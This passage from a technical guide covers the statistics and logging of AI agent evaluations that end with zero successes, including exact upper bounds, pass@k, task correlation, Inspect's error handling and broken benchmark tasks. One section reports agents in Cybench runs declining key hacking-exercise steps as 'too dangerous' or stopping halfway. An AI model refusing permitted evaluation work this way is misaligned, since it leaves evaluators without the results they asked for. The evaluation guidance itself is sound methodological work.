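A first success raises both ends of the range of plausible success rates, while one more failure only slightly lowers the upper end. *First time seeing a rare event* compares the ranges after no successes and after one success for a large number of attempts N. The 95% range is roughly 0 to 3/N after no successes, and roughly 0.1/N to 4.7/N after one success with the Jeffreys prior. The first range is a one-sided limit and the second is a two-sided interval, but the exact one-sided bound also rises from about 3/N to about 4.7/N.

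For the baseline, a single success would raise the exact one-sided bound from 13.9% to 21.6% and Laplace's estimate from 4.5% to 9.1%. The Wilson interval would go from 0–16.1% to 0.9–23.6%. These upper limits rise only moderately, unlike the Wald interval's, but the more important change is that the lower limit rises above zero. If the success is genuine, the agent has the ability, and the remaining question is how often it can use it. It is therefore worth checking the first success by hand for a grading error or a lucky guess.

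### How precise a zero can be

An interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to estimate a small rate usefully. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, therefore judge precision by the relative margin of error, which is half the interval's width divided by the true rate. A margin of 5 percentage points is useful when the rate is 50% but nearly useless when it is 0.1%. They recommend a relative margin between 0.1 and 0.5 and regard anything above 1 as unacceptable when the size of the rate matters.

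Twenty attempts are far too few to estimate a low success rate precisely. If the true rate is 10%, the Wilson interval has excellent coverage (95.7%), but its average relative margin (its half-width divided by the true rate) is 1.32. If the true rate is 1%, the relative margin is 8.7. The margin is slightly larger with Clopper–Pearson, and two newer methods that McGrath and Burke tried did not solve the problem either.

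No zero result can realistically meet their standard. Under the usual formula, a relative margin of 0.5 requires about 15 expected successes when the rate is small, and an evaluation with 15 expected successes would produce no successes less than once in a million repetitions. For the same reason, their finding that the Wald interval performs about as well as the others once the relative margin is below 0.5 doesn't apply to zero results.

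Observing no successes places an upper bound on the success rate. In McGrath and Burke's example, 0 successes in 100 attempts gives a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0 to 3.6%. They call this interval far too wide for finding the order of magnitude of a rare event but perfectly adequate for checking that the rate is below 10%. Similarly, 0 successes in 20 attempts rules out a rate of 50% but does not help distinguish 1% from 0.01%. For a dangerous task that an attacker could attempt thousands of times, that difference may determine whether the model is safe to release.

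### A default, with code

The one-sided 95% exact upper bound is the best default for a zero result reported on its own, because it needs no prior and anyone can check it with a calculator. The baseline's result would be reported as "0 of 20 tasks solved, one attempt each; one-sided 95% exact upper bound 13.9%".

The main objection to exact intervals is that they are too wide. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this reason, and McGrath and Burke also found that Wilson performed best overall. This criticism concerns the two-sided interval across all possible results, not the one-sided bound after zero successes. For 0 of 20, that bound is 13.9%, and no method that guarantees 95% coverage for every success rate can give a lower one. If a method gave a limit of 12%, for example, it would be too low whenever an agent with a true rate of 13% scored 0 of 20. That would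 happen about 6% of the time, more than the 5% that 95% coverage allows.

When a report includes a zero alongside other results with two-sided intervals, the evaluator should use the same two-sided method for all of them, and the Wilson interval is a good choice. The rule of three is accurate enough for mental arithmetic from about 30 attempts upward. At 30 attempts, it gives an upper bound of 10%, compared with the exact bound of 9.5%.

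The Python library SciPy computes all of these. Passing arguments to `proportion_ci` by name is safest, because the code that Bowyer and colleagues print passes them in the wrong order.

```python
from scipy.stats import beta, binomtest

s, n = 0, 20   # successes, attempts

# One-sided 95% exact upper bound: 0.139
upper = binomtest(s, n, alternative="less").proportion_ci(
    confidence_level=0.95, method="exact").high

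# Two-sided 95% intervals: 0 to 0.168 (exact), 0 to 0.161 (Wilson)
result = binomtest(s, n)
exact = result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="exact")
wilson = result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")

# 95% upper limits from a uniform prior (0.133) and a Jeffreys prior (0.090)
uniform = beta.ppf(0.95, s + 1, n - s + 1)
jeffreys = beta.ppf(0.95, s + 0.5, n - s + 0.5)
```

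## How many tasks and attempts does a zero need behind it?

The exact upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), can also be used to plan how many attempts to run. To rule out a success rate r, an evaluator needs enough attempts that a model with that rate would fail them all no more than 5% of the time. The smallest such number is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), rounded up, or roughly 3/r. Ruling out a 10% success rate takes 29 consecutive failures, nine more than the baseline's 20.

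### Planning the number of attempts

| Success rate to rule out | Attempts, all failed (95% confidence) | Attempts, all failed (99% confidence) | Attempts if one may succeed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |

Ruling out a success rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many attempts, but going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more.

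A plan that depends on seeing zero successes can easily fail. Suppose the true success rate is 1% and the evaluator wants to rule out a rate of 10%. With 29 attempts, there is a 25% chance of at least one success, and a single success raises the upper bound to 15%. With 46 attempts, the evaluator can still rule out 10% after one success, which raises the chance of ruling it out to 92%.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bound as an acceptance test for control software that a customer can run but not inspect. The software passes only if the upper bound on the rate of episodes in which it fails or breaks a safety limit is below a threshold. The threshold is set by how much risk the customer tolerates, and the confidence level by how sure the customer wants to be. With the paper's example values of a 5% threshold and 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure or safety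 violation are enough.

The calculation requires independent episodes, so GS and colleagues start each one from a freshly drawn state, with new random noise and a reset simulator. Someone testing a language model can reset the software too, but repeated attempts at the same task still share that task's difficulty.

### Ten tasks with ten attempts each

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks and all 100 fail. The upper bound on its success rate is 3.0% for 100 independent attempts and 26% for ten. The 3.0% bound applies if the evaluator wants to know about these ten tasks, and the 26% bound applies if the question is about new tasks of the same kind. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) treat these as separate goals in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

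For the average success rate on these ten tasks, the 3.0% bound holds even if some tasks are much harder than others. If the tasks have success rates θ₁ to θ₁₀, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is

(1 − θ₁)¹⁰ × (1 − θ₂)¹⁰ × … × (1 − θ₁₀)¹⁰

For a given average success rate, the chance that every attempt fails is highest when all tasks have the same rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks, with an average success rate of 3%. The chance of 100 failures is 4.8% if every task has a rate of 3%, but only 2.8% if one task has a rate of 30% and the others are impossible. An upper bound on the average rate that assumes equally hard tasks therefore still holds when difficulty varies.

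This argument holds only if the evaluator makes the same number of attempts at each task. If the evaluator made 91 attempts at one task and one at each of the other nine, the upper bound on the average would be 25%, because the nine tasks with a single attempt could have high success rates.

When the result is applied to new tasks, the ten tested tasks are a sample from a larger pool. In the worst case, the agent always solves some tasks in the pool and never solves the rest. The other nine attempts at each task then add no information to the first. If the agent can solve a share q of the pool, it fails on all ten sampled tasks with probability (1 − q)¹⁰, which gives an upper bound of 26%. No other mix of difficulties gives a higher bound, because the agent is never more likely to fail all ten attempts at a task than to fail the first.

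Milletarì and Kundu express the difference as a variance. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the observed average is

τ²/M + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(MN)

where τ² is the variance of the success rates across tasks and E means the average over tasks. More attempts shrink only the second term. Take an average rate of 5%, with ten tasks and ten attempts at each. If all tasks are equally hard, the true standard error is 2.2 points. If each task is always or never solvable, it is 6.9 points, and extra attempts can't reduce it. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks either.

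The two bounds can be far apart. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) tested an agent built on E4B, a small version of Google's Gemma 4 model, on bug reports and other issues from public Python projects. The agent failed all 22 runs on tasks from one project, arrow. Nguyen gives an interval of 0% to 15% for the success rate, but warns that such intervals are too narrow when a few tasks account for many runs. The 22 runs covered only three tasks, so the worst-case upper bound for new tasks from the same project is 63%.

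### Filling the gap with a beta-binomial model

The upper bound on the success rate lies between 3.0% and 26%, depending on how strongly the outcomes of attempts at the same task are correlated. If the agent had solved some tasks, its results would indicate the strength of that correlation. A mix of tasks solved in all ten attempts and tasks never solved would suggest strong correlation, while one or two successes on each task would suggest weak correlation. An all-zero record is consistent with both, because 100 failures are likely at any level of correlation if the average success rate is low enough.

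A beta-binomial model makes the assumption explicit. Each task draws its own success rate from a Beta(a, b) distribution, and attempts at that task are then independent. The average success rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two attempts at the same task is 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that a task survives m attempts unsolved is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

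Each factor is closer to 1 than the one before, because every failure makes it more likely that the task is hard. With an average success rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the probability of failure is 90% on the first attempt, 95% on the second after one failure, and 96.7% on the third after two failures.

For ten tasks with ten failures each, the model gives these upper bounds on the success rate for new tasks:

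| Correlation between attempts at a task | Upper bound | Equivalent number of independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4.2% | about 70 |
| 0.5 | 10% | about 29 |
| 1 | 26% | 10 |

Bowyer and colleagues put a prior on the correlation instead of choosing a single value. They wrote their model for groups of related questions, but it also fits repeated attempts at one task. The average success rate has a uniform prior, and a + b has a Gamma(1, 1) prior, which has a mean of 1. With these priors, the 95% upper limit for the ten tasks is about 16%. Keeping the uniform prior but fixing the correlation at 0.1 would lower the limit to 4.2%. Most of this difference comes from the assumption about correlation, and the 100 failures provide little evidence about that assumption.

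In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, this model was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. But they drew the simulated data from the same distributions the model uses as priors, so the result can't show whether those priors suit a particular set of tasks.

When the data exist, it is better to estimate the correlation from a stronger agent's runs on similar tasks. Nguyen's agent succeeded in about 20% of its runs on 128 tasks, and the variation between runs of the same task was 34% of what it would be if every task had the same success rate. This implies a correlation of about 0.66, which would put the upper bound for the ten tasks at about 13%. An agent that solves nothing may have a different correlation, so this estimate is only a guide. A cautious evaluator would report upper bounds of 3.0% for the ten tasks themselves and 26% for new ones, and add a model-based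 figure only with its assumptions stated.

### What a zero implies about further attempts

Users and attackers can often try a task many times. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k. For a task with success rate θ, it is 1 − (1 − θ)^k. After n failures, the upper bound U satisfies (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so (1 − U)^k = 0.05^(k/n), and the upper bound on pass@k is

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

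After 100 failures at a task, this gives 3.0% for one further attempt, 26% for ten, 78% for fifty and 95% for a hundred. In general, after n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next n attempts could be as high as 95%. That is the highest value the data don't exclude, not a forecast. The forecast is about 50% with a uniform prior and about 29% with a Jeffreys prior.

To keep the upper bound on pass@k below 5%, an evaluation needs about 58 failures for every attempt the user is allowed. That means 585 failures if the user gets ten attempts, and about 58,400 if an attacker can make 1,000.

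The formula also holds for averages over tasks of different difficulty, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks has a lower pass@k than equally hard tasks with the same average success rate. The baseline's 20 failures at 20 different tasks are therefore consistent with a pass@5 of up to 53% on similar tasks.

If the evaluator wants to know about new tasks, adding tasks is better than adding attempts per task, unless writing tasks costs much more than running them. With a budget of 100 attempts, ten attempts at each of ten tasks and one attempt at each of 100 tasks both bound pass@10 at 26%. But the 100 tasks also bound the single-attempt success rate at 3.0%, whatever the correlation between attempts at the same task, while the ten tasks guarantee a bound of only 26%. Repeated attempts are worthwhile when the particular tasks matter, for instance when they are the steps of a specific attack.

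The usual estimate of pass@k, which Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give for m attempts with c successes at a task, is

1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. If c is 0, the two counts are equal and the estimate is 0 for every k, with no upper bound attached. It also can't go beyond k = m.

Several researchers have tried to predict pass@k for more attempts than they made. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a beta distribution to the success rates of the individual problems. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit a mixture of up to four beta distributions. With five attempts per task, they predicted two measures of repeated success at 60 attempts with average errors of 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with about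 13 to 15 for a simpler method. These are good results for models with some successes, but their method chooses the distribution that makes the data most likely. After a zero, that distribution gives every task a success rate of zero, so the predicted pass@k is zero however large k is.

A report should also say whether its zero is a count of attempts or tasks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero and near-zero results from AI developers. In one result, OpenAI counted repeated runs at a single task. In another, Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In a report on Gemini, Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. If the baseline had failed 30 times at each of its 20 tasks, the result would still be "0 of 20", but the upper bound on the average success rate on those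 tasks would be 0.5% instead of 13.9%.

### Tasks that no run has solved

A single failure is weak evidence that an agent can't solve a task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from public software projects. They tested three models, each with two sets of tools and two sampling settings. The scores of an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next token (a word or part of a word). In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then diverged, and only one of the runs solved the task.

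One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym tools, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% within five. It would therefore solve about 28% of the tasks it failed at first within the next four attempts. The baseline's 20 single attempts can't show whether it would also solve some tasks after failing them at first.

Nguyen's results show much more persistent failure. The unchanged agent ran eight times on each of 128 tasks, all of which had a reference solution that passed the tests. It solved 10 tasks every time, 35 sometimes and 83 never. Nguyen tested two modified versions of the agent in the same sessions, and together they ran eight times on each of those 83 tasks. They solved 7 of the tasks at least once, succeeding in 10 of 664 runs. None of the three versions solved any of the other 76 tasks, each of which had 16 runs in total.

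Nguyen doesn't credit the modifications with these seven tasks, because a task with a 10% success rate goes unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time. Still, probably few of the 83 tasks were that easy. If all of them had a 10% success rate, the modified versions would have solved about 47, not seven.

The 83 tasks also illustrate a selection error. The unchanged agent failed all 664 of its runs at them, and applying the exact formula to those failures would give an upper bound of 0.45% on its success rate. The modified versions succeeded in 1.5% of their runs at the same tasks, more than three times that bound. The modifications may have helped a little, but the bound was invalid anyway, since the tasks were chosen because the agent had failed them. A valid bound for a group of never-solved tasks requires attempts that weren't used to choose the group.

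With more attempts, the share of unsolved tasks falls towards the share that the agent can never solve, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows for steps in a chain of reasoning. But the share still unsolved after 32 attempts doesn't show how far it will fall, because it includes tasks that are hard but solvable. After 32 failures, the upper bound on the success rate for any one task chosen in advance is still 8.9%.

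*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses a zero to define inability. It studies whether reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, gives the model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. When all 128 samples fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate. The paper classifies a model as unable to solve a problem if its success rate on that problem is below 2.3%.

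An example from Wang and colleagues shows the difficulty with this cutoff. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. They write that such a model would have no successes in 128 samples. The chance of that is 73%, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 samples is 91%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time. Wang and colleagues regard this as a new ability, which is reasonable for a user who can make only a few attempts, but for one who can make thousands, the model already had the ability before training. Scoring the five steps separately would have detected it with far fewer attempts.

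### Stopping at the first success

Running an agent until it succeeds and then reporting one success in n attempts overstates the success rate. If the true rate is θ, the reported rate averages −θ ln θ/(1 − θ), which is 15.8% when θ is 5% and 4.7% when θ is 1%. This happens because an early lucky success ends the test with a high figure, such as 1 of 2, before later failures can lower it.

The same problem arises when an evaluator allows up to ten attempts at each task and stops as soon as the agent solves it. For a task with a 10% success rate per attempt, successes divided by attempts averages 23.5%. The evaluator still knows whether the agent solved each task within ten attempts, so they can report pass@10 but not a per-attempt rate for each task.

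Early stopping doesn't change the upper bound for a zero, provided the evaluator sets the maximum number of attempts in advance. If the rule is to stop at the first success or after 59 attempts, the agent scores zero only by failing all 59, as it would without early stopping, so the upper bound is still 5%. The rule saves attempts when the evaluator only wants to find out whether an agent can do a dangerous task at all. If the agent succeeds on the seventh attempt, the report should state that and the stopping rule, instead of giving a rate of 1 in 7.

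Starting again after a success is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 13.9%, so it fails all 20 attempts in a batch 5% of the time. If the evaluator treats a first batch with a success as a trial run, changes nothing important and runs a second batch, the chance of reporting 0 of 20 rises to 9.8%. Allowing a third batch raises it to 14.3%. The published bound would be the same in every case. The evaluator can prevent this by reporting all the batches or by deciding beforehand which one counts.

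The limits on each attempt need the same treatment, since a longer run may succeed where a shorter one fails. *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem* (2025), a paper about a single mathematics problem, calls for evaluators to register their tests in advance with fixed time limits, mainly because people might secretly help a model during a very long run. For a test that may end in a zero, the registered plan should also state the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and what the evaluator will do after a first success.

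## Did the model fail, or did the run fail?

The 13.9% bound for the baseline assumes that all 20 attempts tested the agent. If the software broke during some of them, those attempts are not evidence about the agent's ability and shouldn't be counted. The evaluator therefore has to identify them before calculating any results. Inspect, the UK AISI framework, has unusually explicit rules for this.

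### Verdicts, errors and unscored attempts

In Inspect, the code that grades an attempt is called a scorer. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes three ways to record an outcome. If the scorer can judge the attempt, it returns a verdict, and the attempt counts in the denominator of the success rate. If something breaks, the program raises an exception, a signal that it cannot continue, and Inspect records an errored attempt, with an error instead of a score. If the scorer finishes without reaching a verdict, for example because a grading model's reply contains no readable grade, the attempt is unscored. Inspect then stores a reason and the value NaN ("not a number"), which its metrics skip.

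An attempt that produced no correct answer gets one of two labels. `INCORRECT` means the answer was wrong or unusable, and `NOANSWER` means there was nothing to grade. Both score 0 and stay in the denominator.

UK AISI illustrates the rules with four attempts at four tasks:

| What happened | Stored value | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered correctly | 1 | yes |
| The model answered incorrectly | 0 | yes |
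| The scoring code crashed | none (error) | no |
| The grading model gave no readable verdict | NaN | no |

The accuracy is 1/2, provided the evaluator has allowed the run to continue after an error. If the third attempt had crashed earlier, while the model was still working, and the evaluator had turned on `score_on_error`, Inspect would have graded whatever the model had produced before the crash. If that was incorrect, the attempt would have counted in the denominator and the accuracy would have been 1/3.

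When a model attempts each task several times, averaging can hide attempts that were never scored. By default, Inspect averages the attempts at each task before it computes the accuracy, and it leaves unscored attempts out of that average. A task with one correct and one unscored attempt gets a score of 1, and the summary lists no unscored tasks. A task with one failure and nine unscored attempts looks the same in the summary as a task with ten failures. The number of scored attempts therefore has to come from the individual scores.

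### Refusals, wrong formats and exhausted budgets

Most attempts that end without an answer count as failures in Inspect, as its default treatment of common cases shows.

| What happened | Default treatment | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the wrong format | `INCORRECT` | yes |
| Empty answer | `NOANSWER`, if the scorer detects it | yes |
| Refusal | Inspect grades whatever the agent produced | yes |
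| Time, token, message or cost limit reached | Inspect grades whatever the agent produced | yes |
| Unreadable verdict from the grading model | NaN | no |
| Failed connection, dead sandbox or bug in the code | Error | no |

(A sandbox is an isolated computer environment in which the agent can safely run commands.)

If the output is unreadable because the model under test did not follow the requested format, it is fair to count that as a failure only if the task states the format and the scorer looks for that same format. An unreadable output from the grading model should not count as a failure by the model under test.

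UK AISI's *Setting Limits* notes that attempts that reach a limit nearly always score as incorrect. This is reasonable for a token budget, which is part of the test. But a clock limit also counts time the agent spends waiting for an overloaded model provider, so an attempt can be scored as a model failure because the server was busy. Inspect offers a `working_limit` that excludes most waiting time. UK AISI recommends setting a clock limit as well, because the measure of working time can miss some of the work.

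Whether to count a refusal as a failure depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A refusal is a failure for a user who wants the task done, but an evaluator who wants to know what the model could do without its safeguards learns only that it was unwilling, not whether it was able. The `fail_on_refusal` option records refusals as errors rather than failures, but UK AISI points out that with the default error setting, the first refusal then ends the entire evaluation.

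The evaluator should write down before the run which attempts will count. Suppose none of the baseline's 20 attempts succeeded, but in five the sandbox crashed, four hit the time limit and two ended in a refusal. The evaluator could report anything from 0 of 9 to 0 of 20, depending on which attempts she counts, and the upper bound on the success rate would range from 28.3% down to 13.9%. A developer who wants the model to look safe has a reason to report 0 of 20. Setting the rules in advance also helps protect an unexpected success from being unfairly thrown out, because people look harder for technical faults in successes they didn't expect than in failures they did.

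### Stopping, retrying and scoring after an error

UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes three settings that control how Inspect handles errors. The first, `fail_on_error`, sets how many errors an evaluation allows. The default, `True`, stops the run at the first error, and `False` lets it continue regardless. A value of 0.1 allows errors in up to 10% of attempts, and a value of 5 allows up to five errors. The baseline's evaluation, in which the sandbox died in five of 20 attempts, would fail at 0.1 but finish at 5. A low threshold is sensible in a final run because many errors suggest a fault in the set-up that may have harmed the other attempts too.

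With `retry_on_error`, Inspect repeats an errored attempt up to a chosen number of times and keeps the original errors in the log. This works well for a dropped network connection, but UK AISI warns that retries can shift the result. If an agent bug appears only on certain kinds of task, those tasks get extra attempts.

Retrying crashed runs can substantially raise a low success rate. Suppose an agent solves a task 5% of the time, fails in the ordinary way 55% of the time and crashes its own tools 40% of the time. Allowing three retries after a crash raises its chance of solving the task from 5% to 8.1%. If the agent still never succeeds, the retries haven't inflated the result. If it succeeds once or twice, those successes may have come from the retries. UK AISI advises comparing the results of retried attempts with those of the rest.

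The third setting, `score_on_error`, is meant for evaluations in which a crash counts as a failure by the agent. It is the wrong choice when the infrastructure is unreliable, because it can count a dead sandbox as a failed attempt. This can happen when the scorer only reads the agent's last message, since it can still return "incorrect" after the sandbox dies. A scorer that needs to run tests inside the sandbox will raise an error instead.

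### Five broken sandboxes in twenty attempts

Suppose the sandbox broke in five of the baseline's 20 attempts and the agent failed the other 15. The result is 0 successes in 15 valid attempts, with an upper bound of 18.1% on the success rate.

Counting the five breakages as failures would give 0 successes in 20 attempts and an upper bound of 13.9% on the success rate, which is too low. An agent with that success rate would fail all 15 valid attempts 10.6% of the time, about twice the accepted 5%.

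Leaving the five attempts out is correct only if the breakages were unrelated to the agent's chance of success, which may not be true. If the right solution involves compiling a large program, for instance, the sandbox may run out of memory just when the agent is taking the right approach. In the worst case, all five attempts would have succeeded, and the upper bound for 5 of 20 is 45.6%. The logs may show whether this is a concern. If the sandboxes broke during start-up, before the agent had done anything, its behaviour can't have caused the problem.

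The best remedy is to fix the sandbox and repeat the five attempts. If the agent fails those as well, it has failed 20 valid attempts and the evaluator can report 13.9%.

### Failures that disappear from the denominator

The opposite mistake is to record ordinary failures as errors, and it usually begins in the scoring code. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* includes a scorer for arithmetic questions that takes the last number in the model's answer. If the answer contains no number, the scorer returns "incorrect" with an explanation. Without that check, the scorer would crash trying to read the last item of an empty list, and the attempt would be recorded as an error instead of an incorrect answer.

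If 12 of the baseline's 20 failures disappeared in this way, the result would be 0 of 8, with an upper bound of 31.2%. That bound is needlessly loose but conservative. The mistake is more serious when a model has some successes, because it inflates the success rate. Suppose a new model solves six of the 20 tasks, gives eight wrong answers and crashes the scorer on the other six. Its success rate is 30%, but the software would report 6 of 14, or 43%.

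If the scorer crashes on all 20 attempts, the evaluation has no result, and the metric should return NaN. An example metric in UK AISI's documentation instead returns 0.0 when its list of scores is empty, so anyone who copied it would report 0% for an evaluation with no valid attempts.

Some programmers try to prevent crashes by catching every exception and returning a score of 0, which records a broken run as a model failure. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the guidelines for a public collection of Inspect evaluations, advises against catching errors without a clear reason, because it is better to fail quickly than to run broken code unnoticed. An evaluation should score bad answers but raise an error when its own code fails.

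### Quantities that have no value after a zero

When a model solves no tasks, its observed success rate is 0%, but some other statistics are undefined because they require dividing by zero. The mean time to success is the total time of the successful attempts divided by their number, which gives 0/0. The cost per solved task also has zero as its denominator, as does the ratio of a new model's success rate to the baseline's when the baseline solves nothing. For example, if the new model solves six of 20 tasks and the baseline none, the ratio is 30%/0%.

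The log should record each of these as an empty value with a reason, such as "no successes in 15 valid attempts". Storing 0 would be seriously misleading. A mean time of 0 minutes would put the baseline at the top of a table of the fastest agents, and a ratio of 0 would mean that the new model had failed completely. Letting the division by zero crash the program is no better, because the crash may lose the valid results too.

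According to UK AISI, Inspect's `aggregate()` function, which can average a recorded quantity over many attempts, has a setting for missing values that offers all three behaviours. The default, `"error"`, raises an exception, and `"zero"` counts each missing value as 0. `"skip"` leaves missing values out and returns NaN if no values remain, which is the right behaviour for time to success.

A related bug turns a real score of zero into missing data. In Python, `if not rate` is true both when `rate` is empty and when it is 0, so code that uses this test to find missing results will discard every model that scored 0%. Inspect Evals recommends using `if rate is None` instead.

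### What the log should hold

For each attempt, the log should hold:

- the task, the attempt number, the exact model version and the prompt
- the full transcript, including the commands the agent ran and their output
- the outcome (success, failure, errored or unscored) and a short reason code
- the answer that the scorer extracted and the grader's explanation
- the limits on time, tokens and cost, how much of each the agent used, and why the attempt ended
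- any error message, and the errors that led to retries

Reason codes let evaluators count failures by type. Inspect's standard codes include `refusal`, `no_response`, `invalid_response_format` and `grader_failed`. They are optional, so scoring may have failed even when no code is recorded.

For the evaluation as a whole, the log needs the planned number of tasks and attempts, the versions of the code and the tasks, and the rules fixed in advance. A summary record for the baseline with five broken sandboxes might look like this:

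```json
{
  "planned_attempts": 20,
  "outcomes": {"success": 0, "failure": 15, "errored": 5, "unscored": 0},
  "failure_reasons": {"wrong_answer": 11, "token_limit": 3, "refusal": 1},
  "success_rate": 0.0,
  "upper_bound": {"value": 0.181, "method": "exact, one-sided 95%", "n": 15},
  "mean_minutes_to_success": {
    "value": null,
    "reason": "no successes in 15 valid attempts"
  }
}
```

Inspect stores much of this automatically. UK AISI's *Log Files* also tells users to check that a log's status is "success" before analysing it. That check is necessary but not sufficient, because a run with a high error threshold can finish as a "success" with a quarter of its attempts missing.

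Evaluators sometimes have to correct a result later, such as after finding a grader bug. Inspect's `edit_score` function keeps the old score and records who changed it and why, while `invalidate_samples` marks attempts as void without deleting them. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, Inspect automatically retries a log with voided attempts if it belongs to a larger set of evaluations. An evaluator who voids only suspicious successes therefore gives the model repeated chances to fail. The same reasons for voiding an attempt must apply to successes and failures.

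### Checking that the test can register a success

Even a clean log with 20 valid failures may come from a test that nobody could pass. A positive control checks for this. It is a run that ought to succeed, so if it fails, the test is at fault.

The easiest control is to give the grader a known correct solution. Inspect Evals recommends including a simple program, called a "gold solver", to do this, much like the program that replays human solutions in ARC-AGI-3. This control checks the grader, but not the agent's prompt, tools or limits.

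An easier task can test the whole set-up if it uses the same tools, answer format and grader as the hard tasks, and if the baseline can solve it nearly every time. If an agent that normally solves the task 90% of the time fails it three times in a row, the set-up is almost certainly broken, since that would happen by chance only once in a thousand times.

Running a stronger model can show whether the hard tasks are possible within the run's limits. Inspect Evals suggests letting a capable model attempt the task to see how many turns, tokens and seconds it needs. If the stronger model needs 300,000 tokens and the baseline was limited to 200,000, the baseline may have scored zero only because its budget was too small. If no model can do the task, a skilled person can attempt it instead.

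Reading transcripts can reveal faults that the controls miss. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to review them. Dubois and colleagues ran Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, ten times, and the scores were unexpectedly low. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught only a few of these refusals because the models phrased them in many ways. They therefore had a language model classify whole transcripts and checked its labels against a human's.

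An evaluator with only 20 failures can read every transcript. Messages such as "command not found" or "permission denied", missing packages and repeated timeouts point to a problem with the environment, although the agent can also cause some of them itself. For larger evaluations, Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling attempts that ended close to a limit, attempts with tool errors, and failures on tasks easier than ones the model solved. A random sample is also useful because the exact bound applies to it. If 59 randomly chosen transcripts contain no failure due to the environment, such failures make up at most 5% of the total, at 95% confidence.

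### Tests that reject correct solutions

A known correct solution can pass a test that rejects most other correct solutions. This happened on a large scale in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. For each task, the grader runs tests that the software project's programmers wrote for the original repair. The original repair passes these tests, so it succeeds as a positive control. Three engineers had also reviewed every task before the benchmark's release in 2024.

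OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. In at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, the tests or the task description had faults serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible.

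The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. One such test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't mention. For example, one task has tests for three bugs but describes only one of them.

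These percentages do not apply to the entire benchmark, since OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500. But evaluators make a similar selection when they build a hard test from tasks that existing models fail, because they collect impossible tasks along with difficult ones. If the baseline's 20 tasks came from the audited group, about 12 would be faulty, and failing the other eight would give an upper bound of 31.2%.

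A grader that rejects some correct solutions loosens the bound on the success rate by an amount the evaluator can calculate. If the grader accepts a correct solution with probability s, an agent with success rate θ passes with probability sθ. The usual upper bound U then applies to sθ, so the bound on θ is U/s. For a grader that accepts half of all correct solutions, the bound after 20 failures is 13.9%/0.5, or 27.8%.

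In February, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It later retracted this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. An automated review flagged 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, while human engineers flagged 249, so even careful audits differ on individual tasks.

A model can still pass some broken tasks. Frontier models had reached 80.3% on the same 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests were too weak and accepted incomplete repairs. Human reviewers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

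### False successes

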